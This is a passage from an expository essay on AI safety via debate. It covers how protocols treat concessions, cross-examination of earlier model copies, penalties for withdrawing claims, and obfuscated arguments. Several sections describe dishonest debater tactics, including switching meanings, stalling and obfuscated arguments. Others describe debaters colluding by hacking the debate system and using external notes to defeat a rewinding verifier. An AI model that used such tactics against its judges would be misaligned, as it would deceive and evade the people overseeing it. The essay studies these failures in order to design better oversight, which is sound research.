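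Probabilities cause a similar difficulty. Kraus and colleagues mention a probabilistic interpretation that violates both cut and cautious monotony. The simplest version accepts a conclusion if its probability, given the premises, is at least 90%. Suppose that a is true in 90 of 100 equally likely cases, b is also true in 90, and both are true in 80. Both pass the threshold. But adding a as a premise leaves only the 90 cases in which a is true, and b is true in 80 of those, or about 89%. Cautious monotony fails because b no longer passes. Cut fails because the probabilities multiply. If a has a probability of 90%, and b has a probability of 90% given a, then b may have a probability of only 81% without a as a premise. A group that adds its conclusions to its premises can therefore end up accepting a conclusion that falls below the threshold on its original evidence.

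These cases count against reusing conclusions as bare facts, but not against reusing them with their grounds attached. If the group records that the bridge is closed "according to a rumour", and later participants give the closure only the weight of a rumour, the bus still counts as on time. It seems reasonable to demand cumulativity only for conclusions that keep their grounds and their strength. Reuse then takes more work, since the record grows with each dialogue and later participants have to consult it.

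Cautious monotony also protects only conclusions that follow from the premises, so it does not cover the advice about walking, which entered the doctors' agreement because nobody challenged it. Adding such statements safely would require something like rational monotony, a stronger condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines alongside the other two. It lets people keep their existing conclusions when they add any statement whose negation does not follow from the premises. A logic can be cumulative without satisfying this condition.

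Both conditions concern everything that follows from a set of premises, but a dialogue usually stops before anyone has worked all of it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes withdraw an inference without learning anything new, because further analysis reveals an inconsistency in the information they already had. After move 3, Paul is winning, but Olga may already know the car's top speed without having mentioned it. If she does, even a cumulative logic would not protect a second dialogue that started from the premise that the car is safe, because that premise never followed from everything the two of them knew.

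## How AI debate protocols treat concessions

AI debates are also designed to stop long before anyone has worked everything out. The judge hears one line of argument and takes much of the rest on trust, so the verdict depends heavily on what it means when a debater concedes a point or lets it pass.

### Giving way in the 2018 proposal

The debate protocol of Irving and colleagues has no move for withdrawing a statement and no commitment store. A debater can say "I was wrong about that," but the judge considers this like any other statement, and no rule determines its effect. The paper's only rules about backing down are that a debater who resigns or switches to a different argument loses.

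Debaters can still commit themselves indirectly. In a game that the researchers tried informally, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything, but each may also reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that she is telling the truth. This inference is reasonable as long as Bob knows the pixel's colour, hasn't used his one reveal and expects the judge to see why the pixel matters.

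A debater can also commit herself by the way she states her case. Suppose Alice says a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. She has accepted everything before the lemma by calling it the first mistake. If Bob shows the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, she cannot start attacking the theorem instead. This stops her from endlessly moving her objection to earlier steps, but it also stops her from correcting herself if she later finds an earlier mistake.

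Under the proposal, debaters who combine many weak pieces of evidence can state how confident they are in each, and an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. A debater may also argue that nobody can settle the question in the time available. The judge should reward this only if the debater shows that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise anyone could plead ignorance to escape a hard question.

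### Free-text debates in 2019

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, with people in all the roles. The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics problems. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. An honest debater defended the correct answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

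At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, in messages of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a question of his own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered. Often both sides repeated slightly different versions of their most convincing point.

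Hamblin's rules let a player avoid almost any question by saying "no commitment," but that reply at least goes on record. In these free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid both defending a claim and withdrawing it, and the judge might not notice.

Some dishonest arguments contained no false step to attack. The debater broke the problem down misleadingly, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when she could only criticise such an argument than when she presented her own.

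Barnes and colleagues give no success rates for these debates, and they developed their later rules mostly by playing among themselves. Their observations show what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Concede or challenge

The rules that followed divide a debate into rounds. In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

1. Both debaters simultaneously give an argument of two to four claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can have at most 250 characters.
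2. Both simultaneously object to the other's argument, with 250 characters for all their objections together. They can object to a particular claim or to how the claims fit together.
3. If the depth limit allows another round, each debater concedes or challenges each objection to her own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. If there are challenged objections, the debate continues on one of them. The winner of the new round wins the whole debate.
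5. If there are none, or the debate has reached its depth limit, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

A debater may also quote an answer from cross-examination in place of an argument. Barnes and colleagues did not settle how to choose the objection in step 4, so as a precaution they let the dishonest debater choose it.

A dispute about how many primes there are up to 20 illustrates the rules. The correct count is eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19.

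| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are nine primes up to 20 | There are eight |
| 2 | There are five primes up to 10 | There are four |
| 3 | There are two primes between 5 and 10 | There is only one |

By the third round, the dishonest debater has said in cross-examination that "between 5 and 10" includes 10 but not 5. Nobody challenges any further objections, so the judge decides. She only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, and 7 is the one prime among them. The honest debater wins this round and therefore the debate about all the numbers up to 20.

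The dishonest debater could have conceded in the first round that there are only four primes up to 10. The objection would then have become part of his argument, and the judge would have seen that his figures no longer added up to nine. Conceding the decisive point is almost the same as losing, so he has a strong reason to keep disputing it.

Honest debaters can also have trouble with this rule. Suppose one correctly writes that there are four primes up to 10, but lists them as 3, 5, 7 and 9. Her opponent objects that 9 is not prime, and she concedes. Her concession adds the correction to her argument, which leaves only three primes in it, and the round gives her no chance to replace the 9 with a 2.

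A concession may also have no effect. Suppose the honest debater raises two objections, one that refutes her opponent's answer and one that is mistaken. On a literal reading of the rules, the opponent can concede the first, challenge the second and choose to continue on that one. If he wins the new round, he wins the debate, although he has conceded the point that refutes him. She can prevent this by raising only objections she is sure of, but then some real errors may go unmentioned.

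Later rules may have fixed this. In a discussion of Demski's question *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), Christiano wrote that the debaters should return to the original debate after arguing about a sub-claim. They could then make new arguments, and one of them might realise that he should concede. Christiano thought it important that a debater who had made an untenable claim eventually be penalised for it, on top of whatever he won or lost in the debate about the sub-claim.

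### What the judge assumes

If a debate ends with rounds left because the debaters have conceded all the objections, the judge is instructed to assume that she would more likely than not have accepted each objection if they had argued about it. She should also assume that the remaining claims have no obvious objections that she would probably have accepted. Neither instruction applies if the debate has reached its depth limit, because the debaters had no chance to respond.

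Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that these instructions were wrong, because debaters concede and object in order to win. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that gives him a better chance. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if she is more likely to win the argument about it than to win the debate after conceding it. If she has a 90% chance of refuting a false but unimportant objection, and a 95% chance of winning the debate if she lets it stand, she should concede it. A judge following these instructions will then assume that the objection is probably valid.

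In the same discussion, Christiano advised making the strength of the assumption depend on how much debate remains. If the debaters could have continued for another N steps and nobody challenged a statement, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it for N steps. She can therefore infer nothing when a statement goes unchallenged on the last turn. Christiano added that the assumption would not be quite true even after training, because the judge would know only that neither debater expected to gain much by arguing about the statement.

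### From "both agree" to "true"

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. They conclude that she can treat any claim both debaters agree on as true.

If at least one of the two debaters accepts only true claims, a claim they both accept can't be false. But honesty isn't enough to guarantee this, because an honest debater can believe something false. She must also have accepted the claim because she thinks it is true, rather than to avoid spending time on it.

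The researchers defend their assumption as a way to make honesty the best strategy, without claiming that the assumption always holds. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, then a debater who wants to win should be honest. What the judge decides when both debaters are lying does not matter for this purpose, because either could do better by switching to honesty.

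This is a good argument about incentives, but it gives little reason to believe an agreed claim in a particular debate. The debaters' agreement is some evidence if both have learned to be honest, but it may not be if they are still learning. Barnes and colleagues had not worked out how the assumption would affect training. They worried that if judges reward only complete honesty, a debater who lies a lot gains nothing by lying a little less.

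Shared mistakes are a problem even for honest debaters. Suppose both debaters overlook 19 and agree that there are three primes between 10 and 20. The honest debater correctly counts four primes up to 10, for a total of seven, while the dishonest one counts five, for a total of eight. They argue about the count up to 10, the honest debater wins, and the verdict is seven. The judge decided the disputed point correctly but rejected the right answer, eight, which the dishonest debater reached because his two errors cancelled out.

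Debaters are especially likely to share mistakes if they are copies of the same model, because they may have the same blind spots. Irving and colleagues recommend using copies to keep the debaters evenly matched, so that neither can tell lies too clever for the other to refute.

Debaters might also agree on a falsehood deliberately. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, but rejected the idea because they could collude by telling lies that fit together. A zero-sum game weakens this incentive because one debater can gain only at the other's expense. However, a sufficiently capable debater might still hack the system that runs the debate so that both win forever. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but would have little reason to if it could share in the benefits.

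Two debaters can let a false claim stand without colluding if neither would gain by correcting it. Both may also fail to find the flaw in a long argument, and under the 2019 rules the judge then assumes the argument is correct. A debater can exploit this rule by making an obfuscated argument.

A judge cannot ignore what the debaters agree on. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a construction in abstract algebra is unique. The debaters, Alice and Bob, both accept three premises that the judge does not understand, but Alice denies the conclusion. The judge can still see that the conclusion follows from the premises and rule for Bob, whereas she could not judge the debate if she insisted on checking the premises herself.

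Demski makes the same point in terms of computation in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. If the judge evaluates every claim on its merits, debate helps her only with problems whose answers she could check once she saw them. When a problem involves a computation too large for her to check, she has to accept claims about it until someone proves them wrong, and debate gets much of its power from these unproven claims.

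### Claims that the verdict does not judge

Barnes told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a judge can verify properties of a whole tree of claims "just by looking at one path down it". The judge of the primes debate learns which of two totals is better, provided the debaters led her to the right place. She does not check the primes above 10 or those up to 5, although the winning total depends on both.

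The judge also does not decide every point in dispute. If the debaters challenge four objections, the debate continues on one, and the judge never rules on the other three. When she rules against a debater, she does not find that the debater's other claims are false. In the primes debate, the dishonest debater may have been right about everything above 10.

An unanswered argument also should not automatically count as accepted. In competitive debating, a team loses credit for failing to answer an argument, but Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by finding one flaw, even if she ignores everything else her opponent said. A debater who refutes one of ten arguments has therefore not conceded the other nine, and she may have had answers to all of them.

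A formal protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which Holland and colleagues use as their example, also leaves uncontested claims unchecked. One debater works through a long computation that involves chance. At each step, she reports how likely the next result is to be a 1. Her opponent may stop the debate at any step and say the report is wrong. The judge then checks only that report. If it is wrong by more than a set margin, the opponent wins. Otherwise the first debater wins, even if one of her earlier reports was badly wrong. If the opponent never stops her, the last result becomes the answer and the judge checks nothing.

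The opponent gets only one objection and can't take it back. Since the judge tolerates small errors, a debater can bias many of her reports slightly without losing. Holland and colleagues show that small biases need not change who wins. Someone who later reused those reports would inherit the biases, even if the verdict was correct.

### What should it cost to withdraw a claim?

This invented example compares rules under which withdrawing a statement carries no penalty, a points penalty or an instant loss. A win is worth 1 point and a loss 0. An honest debater notices that she has said something false that her case does not need. If she says nothing, her opponent has a 50% chance of exposing the mistake, which would make her lose. Otherwise she has a 90% chance of winning, so silence earns her 0.45 points on average. If she withdraws the statement, the judge trusts her slightly less and she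 has an 85% chance of winning, which is worth 0.85 points before any penalty. She should withdraw it if there is no penalty or the penalty is less than 0.4 points. If withdrawing it means losing, she should keep quiet.

A dishonest debater has to make false claims. Suppose each has a 20% chance of going unchallenged, and he has time to try five. If he can withdraw each challenged claim without penalty, he has a 67% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8⁵). If withdrawing a claim loses him the debate, he has only a 20% chance, because he gets only one attempt. If withdrawing a claim instead loses him points, each further attempt gives him a 20% chance of gaining 1 point and an 80% chance of incurring the penalty, so he should stop trying if the penalty is above 0.25 points.

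| Rule | Honest debater who slipped | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing is free | Corrects the mistake | Tries one false claim after another |
| Withdrawing costs 0.3 points | Corrects the mistake | Gives up after one attempt |
| Withdrawing loses the debate | Keeps quiet | Stalls when caught |

A moderate penalty works best here, but only because the honest debater faces an opponent who is good at exposing mistakes. If the opponent had only a 20% chance of exposing her mistake, she could expect 0.72 points by keeping quiet, and any penalty above 0.13 would stop her from correcting it. Any penalty large enough to deter the dishonest debater would then stop her too.

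A judge who only names a winner cannot deduct 0.3 points for a withdrawn claim. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the opposite score. Their aim is to keep a losing debater from taking wild risks, as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. The same scores could include a penalty for withdrawals, but the opponent would gain whatever the speaker lost, and so would have more reason to press weak objections.

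The 2019 rules set no fixed penalty for a concession. It hurts a debater as much as it weakens her argument in the judge's eyes, which can be a lot or not at all. The rules do make stalling harder, because the number of rounds is limited and a debater must concede or challenge each objection while rounds remain. Barnes and colleagues still worried that a dishonest debater could delay or confuse the debate enough to force a draw.

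Irving and colleagues mention the more radical option of using a different pair of agents at each step and rewarding each agent only for its own statement. An agent then has no reason to defend a mistake made by an earlier agent on its side. But the judge has to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking a winner.

Demski proposes another way to make conceding attractive. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, its speaker gains 1 point and the other debater loses 2. A debater who concedes gets 0. The points add up over the debate, so a debater who has already lied gains nothing by continuing to lie. In an ordinary zero-sum debate, the same debater should keep attacking honest arguments as long as he has even a slim chance of winning.

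The loss has to be larger than the gain because the debate may end before anyone answers a lie. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn, and the opponent always defeats the lie if it continues. If a debater loses 1 point when his lie is defeated, he can expect 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points from lying, which is better than conceding. If he loses 2 points, he can expect 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so he should concede. With the 2-point loss, conceding is better whenever the chance of the debate ending is below 50%.

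Vojtech Kovarik had argued that payoffs should stay zero-sum, because otherwise debaters might have to choose between pointing out a flaw and protecting their shared total reward. Demski grants that this is a serious problem if debaters can often convince the judge with bad objections. A debater's safest move may then be to concede at once, even to a lie, rather than lose 2 points repeatedly. After a discussion with Rohin Shah, Demski also conceded that the essay gives little reason to prefer its non-zero-sum payoffs. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play under either system.

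Honest debaters would also concede early under Demski's rules, because they would have no honest objection to a good answer. A judge could not tell whether a debater who conceded quickly agreed with the answer or was afraid to attack it.

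## Cross-examination as a way to hold a debater to a claim

A debater can also abandon a claim without conceding or withdrawing it, by keeping the words and changing their meaning. In the debate about primes, the dishonest debater claimed that there are two primes between 5 and 10. This is true if "between" includes 5, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But he had already counted 5 among the primes up to 5, so the claim doesn't support his total of five primes up to 10. If "between" excludes 5, the claim would support his total if it were true, but it is false.

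Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern. A debater argues that X is true and implies Y, and concludes Y. But X can mean either X1, which is true but does not imply Y, or X2, which implies Y but is false. The debater says he meant X1 if his opponent challenges X, and X2 if she challenges the step from X to Y.

A commitment store would not reveal this, because the sentence X stays in it throughout. When the debater moves from X2 to X1, he in effect retracts the claim that supported Y. Under Walton and Krabbe's rules, he could not openly withdraw X2 and keep using the argument he had built on it.

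If a claim X has only two readings, the honest debater can ask the opponent which one he means. This stops working when explaining X precisely takes more text than the judge can read, because some ambiguity then always remains. The 2019 rules make this likely, since they keep arguments very short and take each small claim out of the context that made its meaning clear. The judge can't solve this by ruling against ambiguous debaters, because with so little space an honest debater will be ambiguous too.

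### The displacement of an iceberg

Barnes and colleagues ran into the problem in their physics debates. An iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. One debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. If we ignore the weight of the air, the iceberg floats when it pushes aside 90 litres of water. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of trapped air might lie below the waterline. Once the air has escaped and water has filled the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline.

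If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement has risen from 70 to 90 litres. But the water level depends on the total displacement of ice and air, which was already 90 litres, so nothing spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but its displacement hasn't increased. The debater can use the first meaning to defend the increase and the second to defend the spill.

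The honest debater can try to explain that the opponent has switched meanings. Barnes and colleagues found that this might work sometimes but was not reliable, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas. They expect the problem to be much worse with concepts the judge has never encountered.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Their solution, cross-examination, works as follows.

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer by her opponent and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
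2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as he was immediately after writing that text.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It knows nothing about the later debate and cannot communicate with other copies.
4. She can ask the question about ten times, choose one of the answers, and quote the exchange to the judge.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it until someone quotes from it. Copying a language model is easy because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023, one can query the same model with the other messages removed from its context.

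In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of her opponent whether "displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. The copy has to answer without knowing which step she will attack, whereas a live opponent could wait to find out and then pick the convenient meaning.

If the copies usually answer "only the ice", she accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step, because water spills only if the total increases. If they usually answer "the ice and the air", she attacks the first part of the argument. Barnes and colleagues suggest pointing out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. She could also point out that the total is still 90 litres. In both cases, she can quote the copy if he later changes the meaning.

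The copies may also refuse to answer or say that neither option is right. She can then rephrase the question to address their concerns. If they are still evasive, she can quote them to show the judge that her opponent is being unhelpful. Barnes and colleagues only hope that this will work.

The opponent gains little by giving different answers at different times. If each copy of him has a 70% chance of answering "only the ice" and otherwise gives the other answer, asking ten copies produces both answers about 97% of the time, and the debater questioning him can show the judge the contradiction. If the copies almost always give the same answer, she may never catch a contradiction, but he is then in effect committed to that meaning.

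This commitment covers only what the debater meant, so he may still be consistently wrong. Barnes and colleagues also suggest using cross-examination before the main debate to collect claims that both sides accept. These claims would bind both debaters, but some could be mistakes they share.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends the range of problems that debate can handle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question (as its square or cube, for example), however long this takes. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

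Irving and colleagues showed that ideal debaters can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, and they illustrate the difference with a long computation.

Suppose a computation takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, and the dishonest debater gives the wrong final state. He also has to say what state the machine was in at the halfway point. If the states are short, the honest debater can see which half contains an error and challenge it. The dishonest debater then has to give the state at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

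Now suppose that a single state is longer than everything the judge can read, so the dishonest debater can only describe the states vaguely. After two rounds, his descriptions of the start, midpoint and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. The start and the end may each fit exponentially many versions of the midpoint, even if no version fits both. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant a midpoint that makes that half correct. The debater with the iceberg did the same thing, but here there are far too many possible meanings for the honest debater to ask about one by one.

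Cross-examination lets her ask a copy from the start of the debate for any single bit of any state, such as the fifth bit at step 300,000. If the copies usually give the same answer to each question, their usual answers form a complete table of the computation, although nobody has written it down. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows, so she knows the table's contents. Since the final state is wrong, the table must contain a wrong step, and she can steer the debate towards it.

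One step of the computation involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater gives the same bits as the table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If he changes a bit, the honest debater asks copies of him from the start of the debate about that bit until one contradicts him. A bit has only two values, so copies without a usual answer would give both about equally often and soon contradict each other.

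The extra power comes from the length of the table, which in a NEXP problem can hold an exponentially long solution that no debater could write out and no judge could read. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorts proposals by the problems they can handle and lists debate with cross-examination as a separate entry. All its results are lower bounds, so debate with cross-examination might handle harder problems too.

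The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may be unable to find the wrong step in such a table, in which case the quoted copies do not help her because she does not know which bit to ask about.

### Two versions for people

Nobody can copy a person as she was ten minutes ago, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes to use in debates between people. The substitutes differ in what they let debaters treat as final.

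In the first, debaters go back and replay part of the debate. Suppose Alice expects Bob to say that "displacement" means only the ice, so she attacks the claim that the water spills. Bob then says it means the ice and the air. They return to the round where he used the word, he confirms which answer he will give, and they continue from there, with Alice free to make different moves.

Bob's answer becomes fixed, but the rounds after it no longer count, including any concessions either debater made in them. Every later move is therefore provisional until they finish the debate without going back again. Once they do, each debater could predict every answer she wanted to use, which is equivalent to both having committed to those answers in advance.

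This version depends on good faith. A debater who expects to lose could keep going back to stop the debate from ending. The debaters also have to tell each other openly what they mean, or they will keep being surprised and going back. In the worst case, a debate could take exponentially long.

The second version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes about what they mean, visible to each other but not to the judge. If Alice suspects that Bob has fitted an answer to later events, she can challenge it. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

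No rounds are replayed, so earlier moves stand. But a successful challenge ends the debate before the judge has decided the question. The verdict then depends on whether two people gave distinguishable answers, which is weak evidence about whether water spills from a tub. An honest pair could lose to a dishonest pair with better notes.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and a commenter on their write-up found a serious flaw. Barnes and colleagues do not specify what happens after a wrong guess. Even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team with a 20% chance of convincing the judge can raise its chance of winning to 50% by challenging any answer and guessing blindly. The challenge also lets the partner read the whole debate, so the team can use it to pass on information.

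Another suggestion in the comments is to let Alice ask Bob and his partner a yes-or-no question and win outright if they disagree. She would then have nothing to guess. But she could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well answer differently. Bob and his partner could also agree to always say yes. Asking one of them, chosen at random, the opposite question would prevent this, as long as they cannot tell which version they received.

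### Evasion, randomness and selective quotation

Barnes and colleagues think a dishonest strategy might defeat cross-examination even when copying is easy, probably through some mixture of evasion and inconsistency. A debater asked whether a claim is true might reply, for example, that the question is badly framed. But Barnes and colleagues argue that he should then be unable to use the claim, because his opponent can quote the reply.

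But sometimes a question is badly framed. The weight of the iceberg, for example, can mean its mass times gravity or the force with which it presses down, and these differ slightly because air also buoys it up. An honest debater might reasonably refuse to answer until she knows which one the questioner means. The judge then has to decide whether she is being careful or stalling, and judges had found stalling hard to recognise in the free-text debates.

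A dishonest debater wants his copies to agree with one another, but he also wants their answers to be unpredictable to his opponent, who is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team has an obvious choice, the other team can work it out and beat it, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think this kind of game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep, so training on it might be unstable.

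The argument for NEXP requires the honest debater to predict her opponent's copies. A commenter doubted that she could do this just because the debaters are copies of each other, since each may spend its effort on understanding its own side. Someone replied that both debaters could run on top of a single model, so that they share its internal activations as well as its weights. That might help, but nobody in the discussion had tried it.

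Selective quotation can hurt honest debaters too. Suppose an honest debater's copies misstate her meaning 5% of the time. If her opponent asks the same question ten times, he has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and he can show the judge only that one. From that one answer, the judge cannot tell whether the debater slipped once or habitually says whatever suits the moment. Showing all ten answers would solve this, but it would take up some of the judge's limited reading time.

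### What became of the idea

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an early proposal to combine cross-examination with transparency tools, so that a debater can look inside its opponent as well as question it. The debater could inspect the opponent's state at any earlier point and show the judge evidence of the opponent's reasoning at that point.

Theorists still use cross-examination, but the meaning of the term has shifted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define it as questioning independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate. They let the judge question the copies too, and let the judge read only selected parts of the debate. In their simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. The judge's work in their protocol grows with the memory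 the computation needs unless cross-examination is allowed, in which case it depends mainly on the length of a single question to a human.

Their protocol for computations that involve chance does use copies. The debaters need random numbers that neither can control, so each asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Neither copy knows the other number, so a dishonest debater cannot steer the result as long as the honest side's number is random. Holland and colleagues call the second debater in this protocol the "cross-examiner", although its main task is to accept each step or stop the debate.

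*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops the copies and uses "cross-examination" for the procedure in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to an error. For a computation of 2²⁰ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. Twenty of them give the location of the supposed error, and the other three are the values she has to check there.

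A written record holds a debater to his claims in much the same way as copies do, because he cannot change an entry once his opponent has pointed to it. But this works only if he can write the whole record down, and the NEXP argument needed copies because the table was too long to write.

Other researchers still regard consistency as the main benefit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that cross-examination penalises a debater for inconsistency between claims at the same level of an argument. X and "X implies Y" are two such claims, so the penalty applies to the iceberg trick. The paper adds that prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol in which one debater estimates how likely the other's sub-claims are to be true, does not penalise this kind of inconsistency. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes cross-examination among the alternative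 debate protocols in its research agenda.

Experimenters have mostly used simpler forms of questioning. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two GPT-4o debaters argued for three rounds about whether a claim was true, and human judges had turns in which they could question either debater. The debaters had seen everything said so far, so they could fit their answers to it. These questions can clarify an argument, but they do not stop a debater from changing what an earlier claim meant.

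*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* also recommended cross-examination in May 2026. A former competitive debater wrote the post and found the 2020 write-up only after publishing it. The recommendation came from American policy debate, in which an opponent questions each speaker for three minutes after each opening speech, and speakers may not introduce new arguments in their later speeches. Here too, the live speaker answers the questions. The recommendation was meant to stop AI critics from saving their strongest criticism for the last turn, when nobody can answer it.

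One researcher who replied thought that extra roles and rules would make debates harder to analyse and might weaken the benefits of training a model against itself. Another pointed out that if both sides must write out their whole argument, debate can handle only problems in a smaller class called MA, in which a judge can quickly check a complete written proof. He added that people might still use such debates in practice at first.

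No published experiment seems to have measured how far questioning an earlier copy improves a judge's accuracy. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the method looked promising in several practical examples, but they gave no success rates.

The closest recent test involves only one model and no debate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier return a model to a saved state and question it again. The model first computes a long message but does not send it. To read one bit of the message, the verifier returns the model to its state just after computing the message and asks for that bit. The model cannot adapt its answer to the verifier's other questions, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the whole message in advance.

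This method does not require an honest opponent, but it works only for computations whose result stays correct when a small fraction of the answers they receive from an outside source, such as a human judge, are wrong. Guan and colleagues tried it on computations that made up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) queries to a simple image classifier. The verifier needed to make a median of about 76 queries. For the largest computation, checking took about an eighth as long as running it directly would have, not counting a one-time preparation step. These results do not show how a language model would behave under such questioning.

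Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the model can use external storage that the verifier does not restore. Likewise, if a debater can save notes to a file during the debate and its earlier copy can open that file, the copy can learn which step is under attack and tailor its answer to it.

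## How much error a verdict tolerates in its supporting claims

Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning of a claim, but it does not help an opponent who cannot tell which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often create this situation with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one has no specific claim to object to.

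### Why an unrefuted claim may still be false

Their simplest example asks whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes, has any smaller factors. The honest debater runs a quick test showing that the number is not prime, and argues that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which without factoring the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. She can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof. If the debate moves to smaller and smaller ranges, almost every range they examine will contain no factor.

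Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that her proof is much easier to check than a factoring problem. They were more worried about their physics questions. They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two that were less than half written out already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step before she could side with the honest debater.

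A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where his own mistake is. He picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support his answer if the judge accepts it. He then defends it with another sub-claim chosen the same way, and repeats this many times. Eventually he is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

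Christiano advised judges to assume that a debater who made an unchallenged claim could have defended it for the rest of the debate. But a debater with an obfuscated argument can usually defend a false claim for that long. Judges also cannot reject every argument that the other debater says contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say this about any long argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins it. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 90% chance of missing the mistake. If the conclusion fails only when at least 250 steps are wrong, ten random checks of a failed argument have at least a 94% chance of finding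 a wrong step.

### Writing the whole argument down

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out every step, as in the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. An honest opponent can then find a mistake by checking each step. Honest debaters need little more computing power than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, if a language model drafts a long contract, a rater needs to read only a few sentences of it.

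This works for problems whose solutions a person could in principle check by reading a complete argument of manageable length. For a large computer program, the debater would have to explain why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Some computations may have no written record that a person could check.

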